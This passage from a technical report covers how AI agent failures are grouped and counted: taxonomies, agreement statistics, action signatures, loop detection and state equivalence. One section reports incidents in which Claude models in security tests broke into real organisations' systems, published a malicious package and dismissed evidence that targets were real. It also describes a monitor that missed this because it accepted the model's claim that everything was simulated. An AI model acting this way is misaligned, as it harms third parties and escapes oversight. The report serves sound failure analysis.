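3. **Group the notes.** The experts compared each new note with earlier ones, and stopped when further transcripts added nothing new.
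4. **Name and define the groups.** The 14 modes fall into three broad categories, covering poor specifications, poor coordination between agents and poor checking of results.
5. **Label new cases.** People or a model decide which modes occur in each new transcript.

Anyone grouping the notes has to choose how fine the categories should be. If one testing agent approves broken code and another never runs the tests, both let a bad program through. MAST separates these failures as "incorrect verification" and "no or incomplete verification". The distinction helps a developer, because the first agent needs a better test and the second has to be made to run its tests. Someone who only wants to know how many bad programs got through could merge the two categories.

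The experts then checked whether they applied the definitions in the same way. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement like Scott's π but calculates it from how often each person used each label. In the first round, three experts labelled five transcripts and κ was 0.24. They rewrote, split, merged, added and deleted failure modes, and after further rounds κ reached 0.88 on 15 transcripts.

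Suppose two experts each mark a failure mode as present 15% of the time. They would agree by chance in 74.5% of cases, mostly because both would mark it absent. A κ of 0.24 then means they agree in about 81% of cases, and a κ of 0.88 means about 97%. The 81% rate is only about 6 percentage points above what chance would produce.

Cemri and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model apply the finished definitions. Its agreement with the experts was 0.77, and a test on systems and tasks not used to develop MAST gave 0.79. The project's dataset later grew to more than 1,600 annotated transcripts from seven systems, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026).

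### What agreement leaves open

A high κ shows that people apply the labels consistently, not that the categories are right. Two people who sorted transcripts by whether they had an odd or even number of lines would have a κ of 1, though the groups would be useless. Revising definitions until people agree can also remove a category that matters but is hard to recognise.

MAST's label "step repetition" illustrates the difference. It means an agent repeats work it has already done, which is easy to recognise. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that investigate technical problems. With Gemini 3 Flash, 71% of successful transcripts contained step repetition, compared with 59% of failed ones. Repeating a step may be part of exploring a problem, so a developer who tried to eliminate it could make the agent worse.

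Agreement can also rise because the labellers see less. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. They read samples by hand and defined eight patterns of failure, such as the "confidence trap", in which the model gives a wrong answer confidently and the user accepts it. Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then labelled 10,000 conversations under three procedures:

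| What the labelling models read | κ for whether and how visibly it failed | κ for pattern of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| A short list of signals from the conversation | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The signals were observations such as "user expresses frustration", which three models had tagged beforehand. Potts and Sudhof chose to show labellers only this list, without the conversation, because that gave the highest agreement. But both labellers worked from the same list, so if it missed a factual error, they could agree and both be wrong. Agreement also varied between patterns of failure. The average κ fell from 0.81 to 0.60 when every pattern counted equally, however common it was.

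With this procedure, Opus 4.6 found some failure in 63% of the 100,000 conversations. In 79% of those conversations, the user gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. A team that collected failures only from complaints would miss most of them, and its taxonomy would describe only the failures that users notice.

The 79% figure needs some care, because 63% of all conversations had only one user message, which left the user no opportunity to complain about the answer. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. Failures were much less common, and most were still invisible, but that second result is almost inevitable when the user sends only one message.

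### Symptoms, faults and causes

The MAST label "step repetition" describes what an observer sees, while another, "unaware of termination conditions", is closer to an explanation. A transcript could have both labels if the agent repeats a step because it doesn't know it should stop. A team that adds up the labels may then count one problem twice.

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, avoid this by labelling every case separately for fault type, symptom and root cause. They analysed by hand a sample of 385 from 13,602 resolved bug reports and code changes in 40 open-source agent projects, and identified 34 types of fault, 12 categories of symptom and 12 of root cause. The most common root cause, at 28.0%, was a mismatch in data formats, as when a model writes output in a structure that the next program can't read. Changes in other software that a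 project depends on caused another 21.9%.

Separate labels for symptom and cause let a support team group failed requests by symptom while a developer groups the same requests by cause. The labels can also show which symptoms are good clues to the cause. Shah and colleagues found that failed requests involving authentication were strongly associated with code that mishandled expiring login credentials. Such associations don't prove causation, but they suggest where to look first.

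Shah and colleagues then surveyed 145 practitioners, and 83.8% said the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered, though some respondents suggested adding problems with coordination between agents. This is evidence that the categories are familiar and useful, but it is weaker evidence that they cover failures practitioners had not noticed. The sample of faults has a similar limit, because it includes only faults that had been reported and resolved.

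### Categories from embeddings and language models

Reading transcripts by hand is slow, so teams may want software to group the failures. Embedding whole transcripts and clustering them is quick, but it tends to group them by subject rather than by kind of mistake. Suppose one agent refunds a customer twice, another refunds the wrong customer, and a third runs a database update twice. The first and third agents made the same kind of mistake, but clustering would likely group the two refund transcripts because they share most of their vocabulary.

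*Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that matching new failures to old ones should be useful because failures within one system tend to recur, but that ordinary text embeddings do not capture the structure of an agent's reasoning. Embedding a short note on what went wrong would remove some of the irrelevant vocabulary, but the result would then depend on who wrote the note.

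Language models can write both the notes and the categories. Kawakoya, Shioji and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses*, tested how repeatable this is for flaws in ordinary software. An analyst and a model had already produced a catalogue of 13 patterns. When models repeated the work independently with the same instructions, all 15 runs produced broadly equivalent sets of patterns, but no names matched. The catalogue's "access without valid guard at use site", for example, became "Missing Bounds Check" in one run and "Pre-Use Validation Gap" in another.

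The runs differed in where they drew the boundaries between patterns, as well as in wording. A team that asked a model for a new taxonomy every month could therefore see categories appear, disappear or change size even though the failures had not changed. Kawakoya and colleagues also found that models kept proposing new categories and could not determine when to stop. The researchers left the final names, boundaries and stopping point to a person.

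Labels became much more consistent once the catalogue was fixed. Five separate sessions of Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the same 32 cases, and κ was at least 0.95 for every set of labels. When GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the cases, their agreement with Opus ranged from 0.50 to 0.88. The κ of at least 0.95 is evidence that one model repeats its own decisions, which matters for tracking trends, but other models do not always apply the definitions in the same way. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that model judges could disagree about the detailed causes of agents' failures even when given the same evidence and definitions.

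Such disagreements can change the result of an experiment. Kawakoya and colleagues gave an agent files that contained known vulnerabilities, with or without the catalogue of patterns. Three models judged whether its findings had the same root cause as the known flaws, in 88 cases:

| Judge | Same root cause, without the catalogue | Same root cause, with the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40 | 42 |
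| GPT-5.4 | 52 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53 | 51 |

Two judges found a small improvement and one found a small decline. The choice of judge changed the count by up to 13, far more than the catalogue did. When the judges also accepted related flaws with the same failure mechanism, all three found an improvement of two to six cases. The catalogue may therefore help an agent look for the right kind of problem without helping it identify the exact flaw.

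Experts who build a taxonomy have read the cases and can explain each boundary, but they can read only a limited number. A failure mode that occurs in 1% of transcripts has a 22% chance of being absent from a random sample of 150, and one that occurs in 0.1% has an 86% chance. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured this problem with 3,211 failed transcripts and 26 detailed labels. Random samples of 50 contained all the broad categories but only about 81% of the detailed labels. Samples of 500 contained 95%, and even samples of 2,000 sometimes missed one. One of the rarest labels was for agents that treated two distinct answers as equivalent.

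It makes sense for experts to write the categories from a small sample and for a model to label the rest, with an "other" category that people read regularly. If that category starts to fill with similar cases, the taxonomy needs a new entry. Potts and Sudhof's equivalent category contained only ten of the 100,000 conversations. Their patterns may be nearly complete, or broad patterns may have absorbed unusual cases. Their most common pattern, the "walkaway", covers conversations that end abruptly, which can happen for many reasons.

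### Four incidents, counted several ways

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real computer systems during security tests. The models were supposed to break into fictional companies and retrieve a piece of hidden information. Anthropic told them that they had no internet access, but the test environments were connected to the internet by mistake. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes what each model did:

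- **Claude Mythos 5**, in one run, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7**, in four runs, attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target.
- **An internal research model**, in one run, lost contact with its target and broke into unrelated systems at nearby network addresses.
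- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6**, in one run, accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work, and it eventually broke into another organisation's machine.

| Criterion of sameness | Count | How the cases group |
|---|---|---|
| Same run | 7 | Every run is separate |
| Same event | 4 | The four Opus 4.7 runs count as one |
| Same model | 4 | The same groups as for events |
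| Same misconfiguration | 1 or 3 | All together, or by route to the internet |
| Same behaviour | 1 or 2 | All together, or by what the model assumed about its targets |

Anthropic counts the four Opus 4.7 runs as one incident because they affected the same company. That works for counting victims, but anyone estimating how often the model behaves this way should count runs, because each was a new opportunity to stop. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model recognised the system as real in all four runs and never stopped because of this.

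Counting by model and counting by event both give a total of four, but only by coincidence. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. Including it would raise the number of events to five but leave the number of models at four. Under Atherton and McGregor's definition, Anthropic's four incidents are related but not variants of one another, unless an editor treats all Claude models as one system.

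All four incidents share a misconfiguration in the broad sense that the test was connected to the internet, but they fall into three kinds when grouped by the route the model used. Opus 4.7 had a direct connection, Mythos 5 found credentials that gave it access, and the other two models went through machines in the test environment. The early Opus 4.6 run also had the fault that stopped the model from giving up. The broad description is a good start for someone repairing the tests, since Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

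The August incident shows why fixing misconfigurations is not enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the UK testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Nothing was misconfigured, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

Anthropic identified two behaviours that recurred across its own four cases, at different levels of severity: biased reasoning, in which a model dismissed evidence that its targets were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task. A finer grouping separates the models by their assumptions. Mythos 5 and the research model mostly described the internet around them as a simulation. The early Opus 4.6 never did, and Opus 4.7 said it had found a real company, but both assumed their targets were part of the exercise.

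Researchers tested some of these differences by restarting the models partway through the transcripts and changing the evidence. When they inserted a statement into the research model's reasoning that the target was real, the model stopped every time. Further evidence that the company was real only slightly reduced how often Opus 4.7 acted against it, from 69% to about 67% of reruns. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

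By the same-fix criterion, these are two failures if the fix is to make clearer what is real, but they may be one if the fix is to state which systems are off limits. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 of those limits immediately before its next action, it stopped 90% of the time. This fell to 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier, and Anthropic saw the same weakening in the Opus 4.7 and research-model cases.

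Anthropic's classification changed as it learned more. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as intended. In September it judged the models' behaviour misaligned. In July it had also praised the research model for stopping once it recognised a real company. When researchers reran the model from that point, it backed down within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. An incident record that keeps the event separate from its suspected cause can stay accurate after such revisions, but a July count of "operational failures" would now be wrong.

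### A rare severe case in a large mild group

After the incidents, Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for milder examples of biased reasoning and sorted them into eight forms. The most common, at 42.1% of the flagged episodes, was reasoning that a violation did not matter because the tests would not check for it. The form most like the PyPI incident, "This isn't real", made up 0.5%.

A single rate for the whole group would hide almost any change in that form. Late in training, about 2% of all episodes contained some biased reasoning, and "This isn't real" appeared in roughly one episode in 10,000. If it had doubled in frequency and nothing else had changed, the overall rate would have risen from 2.00% to 2.01%. A reviewer who read 20 random examples from the group would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing "This isn't real" even once.

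A separate category also makes it easier to find what needs repair. When Anthropic looked specifically for reckless, dishonest or destructive acts that Mythos 5 excused because its surroundings were simulated, it found them in about 0.025% of training episodes. They were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which were faulty and had no proper solution. Examining the average case of biased reasoning would not have led anyone to those tasks. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of the environments.

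This does not prove that the rare form was a missed warning. In training, the model was right that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is unsure how closely the mild cases relate to the severe one, and it found no single root cause for the behaviour.

A labeller can put a severe case in a mild group by accepting the model's explanation of it. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, itself a Claude model, on the PyPI transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's claim in its reasoning that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A team that sorts failures with a model could therefore label each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, and have a person read the cases where the labels differ.

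## When two agent actions are the same

Sorting the failures in a transcript also means deciding where one action ends and another begins. Suppose an agent saves its work with the command `cp summary.txt audit/0412.txt`, but `audit/0412.txt` already holds evidence for an investigation. The command saves the work, overwrites the evidence and triggers an alert from a program that watches the folder. A log could record this as one action or three.

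### One action or several

If an agent saves a file and overwrites evidence with one command, the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson would count one action. In Anscombe's example, a man moves his arm, operates a pump, refills a house's water supply and poisons the people who live there. She held that he performs one action with four descriptions. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, gives the same account of someone who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. In their view, an action can be intentional under one description and not under another, so the agent may have meant to save the file without meaning to overwrite the evidence.

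Alvin Goldman held that two acts are identical only if they involve the same agent, the same property and the same time. He would count saving a file and overwriting evidence as different acts, even if an agent does both at once, because they are different properties: an agent can do either without the other. He said that one such act "generates" another, as flipping a switch generates turning on the light.

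*Act individuation and basic acts* (2004), a seminar handout, sets out arguments for and against the view that killing someone by pulling a trigger is a single action. One of Goldman's arguments against it uses Leibniz's Law, which says that identical things share every property. If John killed Smith by pulling a trigger, then pulling the trigger caused the gun to go off, but it sounds wrong to say that killing Smith caused the gun to go off. Another argument is that John killed Smith by pulling the trigger but did not pull the trigger by killing Smith, and nothing can stand in a one-way relation to itself. Defenders of the single action can reply that killing Smith did cause the gun to go off, odd as that sounds, because the killing consisted in pulling the trigger.

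The main objection to Goldman's rule is that it produces too many acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* points out that, under this rule, a man who pumps water at noon while smiling would perform three different pumpings.

Counting an action once or once per description changes any rate calculated from a log. If an agent runs 100 commands and one overwrites evidence, the rate is 1% of commands. If each description counts as an act, the rate depends on how many descriptions the log includes, and a developer could lower it by adding harmless ones. The command is therefore the better unit for rates.

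Goldman's count is more useful for approvals. Suppose a person approved saving the summary. If saving the summary and overwriting the evidence are the same action, Leibniz's Law seems to imply that the person approved both. Someone who sides with Davidson can answer that approval, like intention, applies to an action only under a description. But a log that records only "approved: yes" doesn't show which description the person approved. Jennifer Hornsby suggests saying that the agent performed one action and did several things, which fits both needs. A log can give each command one row, list its effects separately, and mark which ones someone approved.

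How many actions people count may depend on whether the effects are good or bad. In *How Many Theories of Act Individuation Are There?* (2008), Ulatowski gave 75 students one of two stories about a man who pumps water and doesn't care what is in it. When the water poisoned the household, 61% said that operating the pump and poisoning the people were the same thing. When the water contained an antibiotic that saved them, 87% said that operating the pump and saving the people were distinct. The experiment used a single pair of stories with philosophy students at one university. Still, it gives a reason to decide what counts as one action before reviewers see how a run turned out.

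### Four working criteria

Software that compares agents' actions uses one or more of these criteria:

- **Identical call:** the agent used the same tool with the same arguments, character for character.
- **Identical call after normalisation:** the calls match once software has put them in a standard form.
- **Same resulting state:** the actions leave the files, accounts or other systems in the same condition.
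- **Same intention:** the agent was trying to do the same thing.

The four deletions at the start of this report show that these criteria can group the same actions differently. Software can apply the first two using only the log. It also has to inspect the system to compare resulting states, and someone has to interpret the agent's behaviour to compare intentions. Comparing intentions can still reveal a problem that the other criteria miss, because a model can return to the same plan without repeating a call. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that kept returning to the same plan after the plan had failed.

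### Building an action signature

An action signature is a shortened, standardised description of an action. Suppose an agent makes this call:

`find_orders(status="late", customer=17, request_id="a91f", sent_at="10:02:15")`

Software can turn it into a signature in four steps:

1. **Sort the arguments.** It puts them in alphabetical order and removes stray spaces, so the order in which the model wrote them makes no difference.
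2. **Remove timestamps and identifiers.** It drops `request_id` and `sent_at`, which change with every call. That leaves `find_orders(customer=17, status="late")`.
3. **Hash the call.** It converts this text into a short fingerprint.
4. **Add the result.** It hashes what the tool returned and attaches that to the first fingerprint.

Most of the errors come from the second step. If it also dropped `customer=17`, it would merge lookups of different customers. The software needs to process the result the same way as the call. If a tool adds "completed in 0.31 seconds" to its output, two identical searches will have different signatures unless the software removes that line.

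Existing systems ignore very different amounts of detail when they compare actions. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) requires the arguments to match byte for byte, so reading the next page of a file counts as a new action. At the other extreme, sgr-agent, an open-source library for building agents, compares shell commands by a signature that omits every option and everything after the first command in a chain. It also treats several search programs as one. This correctly matches `rg -n 'TODO' src/` with `grep -rn "TODO" src/`, which run the same search. But it also matches `grep TODO notes.txt` with `grep -v TODO notes.txt`, even though `-v` makes `grep` print the lines that don't contain "TODO" instead of the lines that do.

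A loose signature like this may be good enough to detect that an agent is stuck in a loop, where mistaking two different actions for the same one leads to an unnecessary warning. It would be a poor basis for approvals. `git push` and `git push --force` have the same signature in sgr-agent, but the second can erase other people's work.

Actions by agents that use a screen need another kind of normalisation, because two clicks on the same button seldom land on the same pixel. *CANDID* (2026) groups clicks by location, within a set tolerance, and keeps the full text of anything the agent types. Any tolerance can lead to grouping errors. If the software divides the screen into squares, two clicks a pixel apart can land in different squares. If it groups clicks by the distance between them instead, a chain of closely spaced clicks can put two different buttons in the same group.

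### Repeats, alternation and unchanged output

To detect repeats, software compares each signature with the previous one, adding one to a counter when they match and resetting it when they don't. This misses an agent that alternates between reading a file and listing a folder, because no two consecutive actions match. Software can detect alternation by comparing the last two signatures with the two before them, or by counting how often each signature occurs in a recent window. It can detect unchanged output by comparing only the results, regardless of the calls. AutoControl's *Stuck-Loop Guard (Agent Loop Progress Detection)* describes a tool that checks for all three patterns. In its example, the tool warns after 8 steps and signals a stop after 15.

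The table applies these tests to ordinary situations:

| What the agent does | Same call? | Same call and result? | Unchanged output? | Is it stuck? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks a job that reports 10%, 20%, 30% | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checks a job that reports "running" each time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the job is overdue |
| Retries after the same network error | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the fault is lasting |
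| Rewords a search and gets the same pages | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| Runs three different searches that find nothing | No | No | Yes | Not if it is ruling things out |

Adding the result to the signature therefore helps with only some polling (repeatedly checking whether something has finished). An agent that checks a ten-minute job every 30 seconds may receive the reply "running" about twenty times, which would exceed AutoControl's limit of 15 and the lower limits of most other tools. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a detector that reacts within three repetitions of the same call but offers the option to let the call through once. Alternatively, each waiting task could have its own deadline, since elapsed time is better evidence of a problem here than the number of checks.

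Retries need a limit as well. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, the software reminds the agent after five identical calls and ends the run after eight identical failures. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects for loops that could run forever. The scanner reported 74, and people confirmed 68 of them. In all 68, the root cause was that nothing reliably limited the repetition.

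A retry can also have a different effect from the original call, even when both have the same text and return the same error message. If a payment request times out, the payment may still have gone through, and an identical request could pay the supplier twice.

Alternating between actions can also be legitimate. A programmer edits code, runs the tests, edits again and runs the same tests again. With a stop threshold of six, sgr-agent checks the last 12 actions and signals a stop if one signature appears six times. An agent that worked like this programmer would reach the limit at its sixth test run, even if every edit had fixed a bug. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a test of how coding agents work, avoids this by not counting repeated validation, commands whose output changes over time, or intended batches as duplicate steps.

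### How often repeated calls are useful

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, measured how much the result matters. They define a loop as a repeated call that returns the same observation as before. In symbols, step *t* has the signature

$$x_t = (\kappa(a_t),\, o_t)$$

where κ puts the call *a* into a standard form and *o* is the observation. A step is a repeat if any earlier step in the run had the same signature.

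The small model Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs on a set of tool-use tasks when it could see its full history, and in 57.3% when software summarised the older history to save space. Chen and colleagues then trained the model on its own mistakes, using each repeated action as a bad example and the action that later broke the loop as a good one. Loops fell to 6.1% of runs, and the average number of steps per task fell from 15.0 to 4.7, while the success rate stayed about the same.

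The share of the model's repeated calls that returned new information rose from 29.9% before training to 69.8% after. A detector that compared only the calls would therefore have been wrong about roughly three in ten repeats before training and seven in ten after. As an agent gets better at avoiding pointless repetition, a larger share of its remaining repeats is useful, so a team should recheck its detector whenever it changes the model.

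Chen and colleagues also tried a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result. The model still proposed calls it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. Such a blocker would be harmful when an agent polls a job, because it would keep returning the stored answer "running" after the job had finished.

Loop rates from different studies are hard to compare. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* found repetitive action in 12.4% of one model's runs and 28.9% of another's, but it counted only identical calls on three or more turns in a row and did not compare what those calls returned. In one of its examples, an agent typed "HEAD NORTH" three times. The study treats the agent as stuck, which may well be right, but in a text-based game the same three commands could move a player through three rooms.

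A warning can change an agent's behaviour without improving its work. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) monitored coding agents during 1,350 attempts to fix bugs, including some unassisted attempts for comparison. Depending on the setting, agents made a real change of approach after 61.6% to 90.9% of justified warnings about longer unproductive stretches. Overall, they made about as many successful repairs as they did without warnings.

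### When two states are equivalent

The criterion "same resulting state" needs a definition of "same", because two states of a computer are almost never identical in every detail. Computer scientists have a strict definition called bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if they look the same to an observer and every action possible in either state is also possible in the other and leads to bisimilar states.

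Suppose a file can be in four states, and an observer can see only whether it appears in its folder. The agent can delete the file, which moves it to a recycle bin, or restore it.

| State | Does the folder list it? | After "delete" | After "restore" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Yes | In the bin | Present |
| In the bin | No | In the bin | Present |
| Erased | No | Erased | Erased |
| Overwritten | No | Overwritten | Overwritten |

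We can find the equivalent states by first grouping those that look alike. "Present" is on its own, and the other three are together because the folder lists no file. We then look for an action that takes members of one group to different groups. "Restore" brings the file back from the bin but does nothing to an erased or overwritten file, so the bin state becomes a separate group. Neither action takes "erased" and "overwritten" to different groups, so the process stops with three groups.

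By extension, two actions are equivalent in a given state if they lead to bisimilar states. When the file is present, erasing it and overwriting it are equivalent, but moving it to the bin is not equivalent to either. If the file has already been erased, "delete" and "restore" are equivalent because neither does anything. So whether two commands count as the same depends on the state in which the agent runs them, which a signature based only on the call cannot capture.

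The answer also depends on which actions the analysis includes. Suppose an investigator has a tool that can recover erased files but not overwritten ones. Once the analysis includes using that tool, "erased" and "overwritten" are no longer bisimilar. An overseer who leaves out the investigator's options could treat a recoverable loss and a permanent one as the same.

When outcomes are uncertain, the probabilities have to match as well. Two states *s* and *t* belong together only if they bring the same immediate reward and, for every action *a* and every group *C*,

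$$\sum_{s' \in C} P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{s' \in C} P(s' \mid t, a)$$

If restoring a file works 99% of the time from one bin and 90% from another, the bins are in different groups. States in real systems rarely match exactly, so researchers can instead measure how far apart two states are and accept small differences, but sameness is then no longer transitive.

Bisimulation is one form of state abstraction, which means replacing many detailed states with fewer, broader ones. Other forms discard more detail. For example, one might record only the best action in each state. If the best action is to leave a file alone whether or not it has a backup, this abstraction merges the two cases. That is fine for an agent that always chooses the best action, but an overseer has to plan for bad choices too, and deleting the file does far more damage when there is no backup.

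### Checking the end state or the sequence

Designers of agent tests also have to choose which differences to ignore. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains that in τ-Bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, an agent passes if it leaves the database in a state equivalent to a target state. The test's designers produce the target state by running a correct sequence of calls, but the agent can reach it through any sequence. Other tests compare the agent's calls with a reference sequence.

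In the table's example, the reference sequence is to look up an order, read the refund policy and refund £20. The final-state check compares only the amount refunded, and the sequence check requires the same tool calls in the same order.

| What the agent does | Final-state check | Sequence check | Should it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the policy, looks up the order, refunds £20 | Pass | Fail | Yes |
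| Refunds £20 without reading the policy | Pass | Fail | No, if the rules require reading it |
| Refunds £200, cancels that, refunds £20 | Pass | Fail | Probably not |
| Opens another customer's file, then follows the reference | Pass | Fail | No |
| Follows the reference but tells the customer there is no refund | Pass | Pass | No |

The final-state check passes lucky guesses and misses any harm that the agent reversed or that left no trace in the database. The sequence check catches most of these problems but also fails an agent for doing two harmless steps in a different order. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) points out that many requests have several valid solutions, so it scores each run for inefficiency, invented information and ability to adapt instead of comparing the run with a single reference solution.

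*trajectory-judge* (2026) shows that requiring a particular sequence of actions can catch faults but also flag runs that may be valid. Its original eight rules missed every case where an agent used the wrong tool, because none of them specified an order. A rule that required a particular sequence caught all 50 of these faults and raised no false alarms on clean runs, but it also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the checker had passed. Some of those agents may have skipped a step that mattered, but the rule alone can't distinguish them from agents that found another valid route.

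Most tests work better with a final-state check and a short list of other requirements. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) judges both the final state and what the agent told the user, which would catch the last case in the table. *GroundEval* (2026) also checks whether the agent was allowed to see the information it used, which would catch the agent that opened another customer's file. A test can require the agent to read the policy before paying a refund without fixing the order of its other actions.

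### Ninety-eight paths in 100 runs

A strict definition of "same sequence" can also make agents look less predictable than they are. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), Erdem had four models each attack a deliberately vulnerable computer with three services 100 times. GPT-4o-mini used 98 "unique attack strategies", Qwen2.5-coder used 69, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used 48 and Claude Sonnet 4 used 28.

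A strategy here means the ordered list of phases in a run. The model labelled its phase at each step, for example exploring the target or attacking the web service. Two runs counted as the same strategy only if every label matched in order, so a single extra step of exploration made it a different strategy.

Long runs rarely match under this definition. Suppose a model has one standard plan and a 10% chance of departing from it at each step. It would follow the plan exactly in about 28% of 12-step runs and 8% of 24-step runs. GPT-4o-mini averaged 24 steps, the most of the four models. Length explains only part of the difference, since Gemini averaged more steps than Qwen but had fewer distinct sequences.

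Other definitions of a path give much smaller numbers:

| Two GPT-4o-mini runs are the same if they share | Result |
|---|---|
| Every phase label, in order | 98 different paths |
| The set of services they broke into | At most 8 different paths |
| The first service they attacked | 82 runs began with the same one |

All 56 of the model's fully successful runs had different sequences, yet by outcome they are one group. A defender who wants to recognise an attack from its opening moves would find this model fairly predictable. One who tried to match the full list of phases would almost never see the same list twice. The number 98 is therefore evidence of variation in detail, not of 98 different plans. (Erdem also writes that only two runs shared a sequence, which would make 99 distinct sequences.)

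The labels caused a false merge too. Erdem's software recorded most failed calls to Claude as "refused", the same label it would have used if the model had declined to attack. An earlier draft of the study therefore reported that Claude refused in 42% of runs. When Erdem read the logs, he found that all 91 "refusals" were messages that Anthropic's servers were overloaded. The same errors cut 32 runs short and left them with nearly identical sequences, which helps explain why Claude seemed to have so few strategies. Claude also ran at a higher temperature than the other models, so its strategy count isn't comparable with theirs.

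### Grouping repeated alerts

Monitoring software may raise an alert every time an action breaks a rule. If an agent tries to write to a forbidden folder 40 times in ten minutes, a reviewer needs one alert with a count of 40. The usual method is to group alerts that have the same rule, agent and target and occur close together in time.

The definition of "close together" can cause both kinds of error. With fixed one-hour windows, alerts at 10:58 and 11:02 fall into different groups even if they concern the same problem. If an alert instead joins a group when it comes within ten minutes of the previous one, a problem that recurs every nine minutes forms one group that lasts all day. An evening alert may then stay hidden under one that somebody dismissed that morning.

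The comparison should include each action's outcome. If the software blocked 40 attempts and the 41st succeeded, the successful one needs its own alert. A single command can also break several rules, as the `cp` command at the start of this section might. Grouping alerts by command before counting them avoids counting one action several times.

### Harmless actions that add up

Grouping can also hide harm that no single action causes. Suppose an agent deletes one of the two copies of a file on Monday to free up space, then deletes the other on Tuesday for the same reason. Either deletion alone would have been harmless, but together they destroy the file. A reviewer who approved the first deletion and treated the second as a repeat would have approved destroying the file.

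In bisimulation terms, the agent ran similar commands in states that were not equivalent. Software can catch this by checking a condition on the whole system after every action, such as "at least one copy exists", instead of judging each action alone. It can also keep a running total for harms that grow gradually, such as spending or the private data an agent has collected.

In a more serious example from Erdem's study, Qwen2.5-coder found login details through one service and tried them on another in 57% of its runs, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 49%. The prompt contained no instruction to do this. Opening a shared file and logging in with a password are both routine actions. They are parts of one intrusion here because the password came from the file, so a reviewer has to trace information from one action to the next. Yang and colleagues describe a milder form of the problem, in which individually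 valid calls make up an unproductive sequence.

Deciding which actions belong to the same sequence is another matching problem. If software links any two actions that touch the same file, account or piece of data, nearly everything an agent does in a week may end up in one group. If it links only consecutive actions, it will separate a deletion on Monday from a related one on Tuesday. A workable compromise is to group every action that affects something that needs protection, such as a set of records or a payment account, however far apart the actions are. This misses harms that nobody thought to list, so people still need to read some complete transcripts.

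## How wrong merges and splits change estimates of risk

Suppose a team receives twenty reports about one program. Ten describe flaw A, six describe B, three describe C and one describes D, which is the only critical flaw. The team groups the reports, then estimates how many flaws it has found, how common each one is, how serious the worst one is and how likely the next report is to reveal something new. One matching error can change all four estimates:

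| Estimate | Correct groups | D merged into A | Two reports of A listed as separate flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Share of reports about the largest group | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Critical flaws on the list | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Chance that the next report reveals a new flaw | 5% | 0% | 15% |

The false merge can hide the critical flaw and also makes the search look complete. The false splits inflate the count, as duplicate crashes did on a far larger scale in Klees and colleagues' experiment.

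Errors in estimated frequency matter most when a team uses a cut-off. If the team repairs only failures that affect at least 3% of runs, a failure that affects 4% goes unrepaired when software splits it into two failures of 2% each.

The method for rating a group's severity determines whether the merged list still shows a critical flaw. If the group keeps the rating of its first report, D probably disappears. Using the highest rating in the group avoids this, but that rating becomes less reliable as the group grows. If each report of a minor flaw has a 10% chance of wrongly calling it critical, ten independent reports have a 65% chance of including at least one mistake.

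### Estimating what nobody has found

The last row of the table uses the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for codebreaking in the Second World War. If a team has *n* reports, and *f* flaws have exactly one report each, the chance that the next report reveals a new flaw is about

$$\frac{f}{n}$$

The reason is that a report would have been new to someone who had only the other reports only if no other report described the same flaw. In the example, that is true of one report in twenty, the one about D. The correction for semantic entropy described earlier relies on the same idea.

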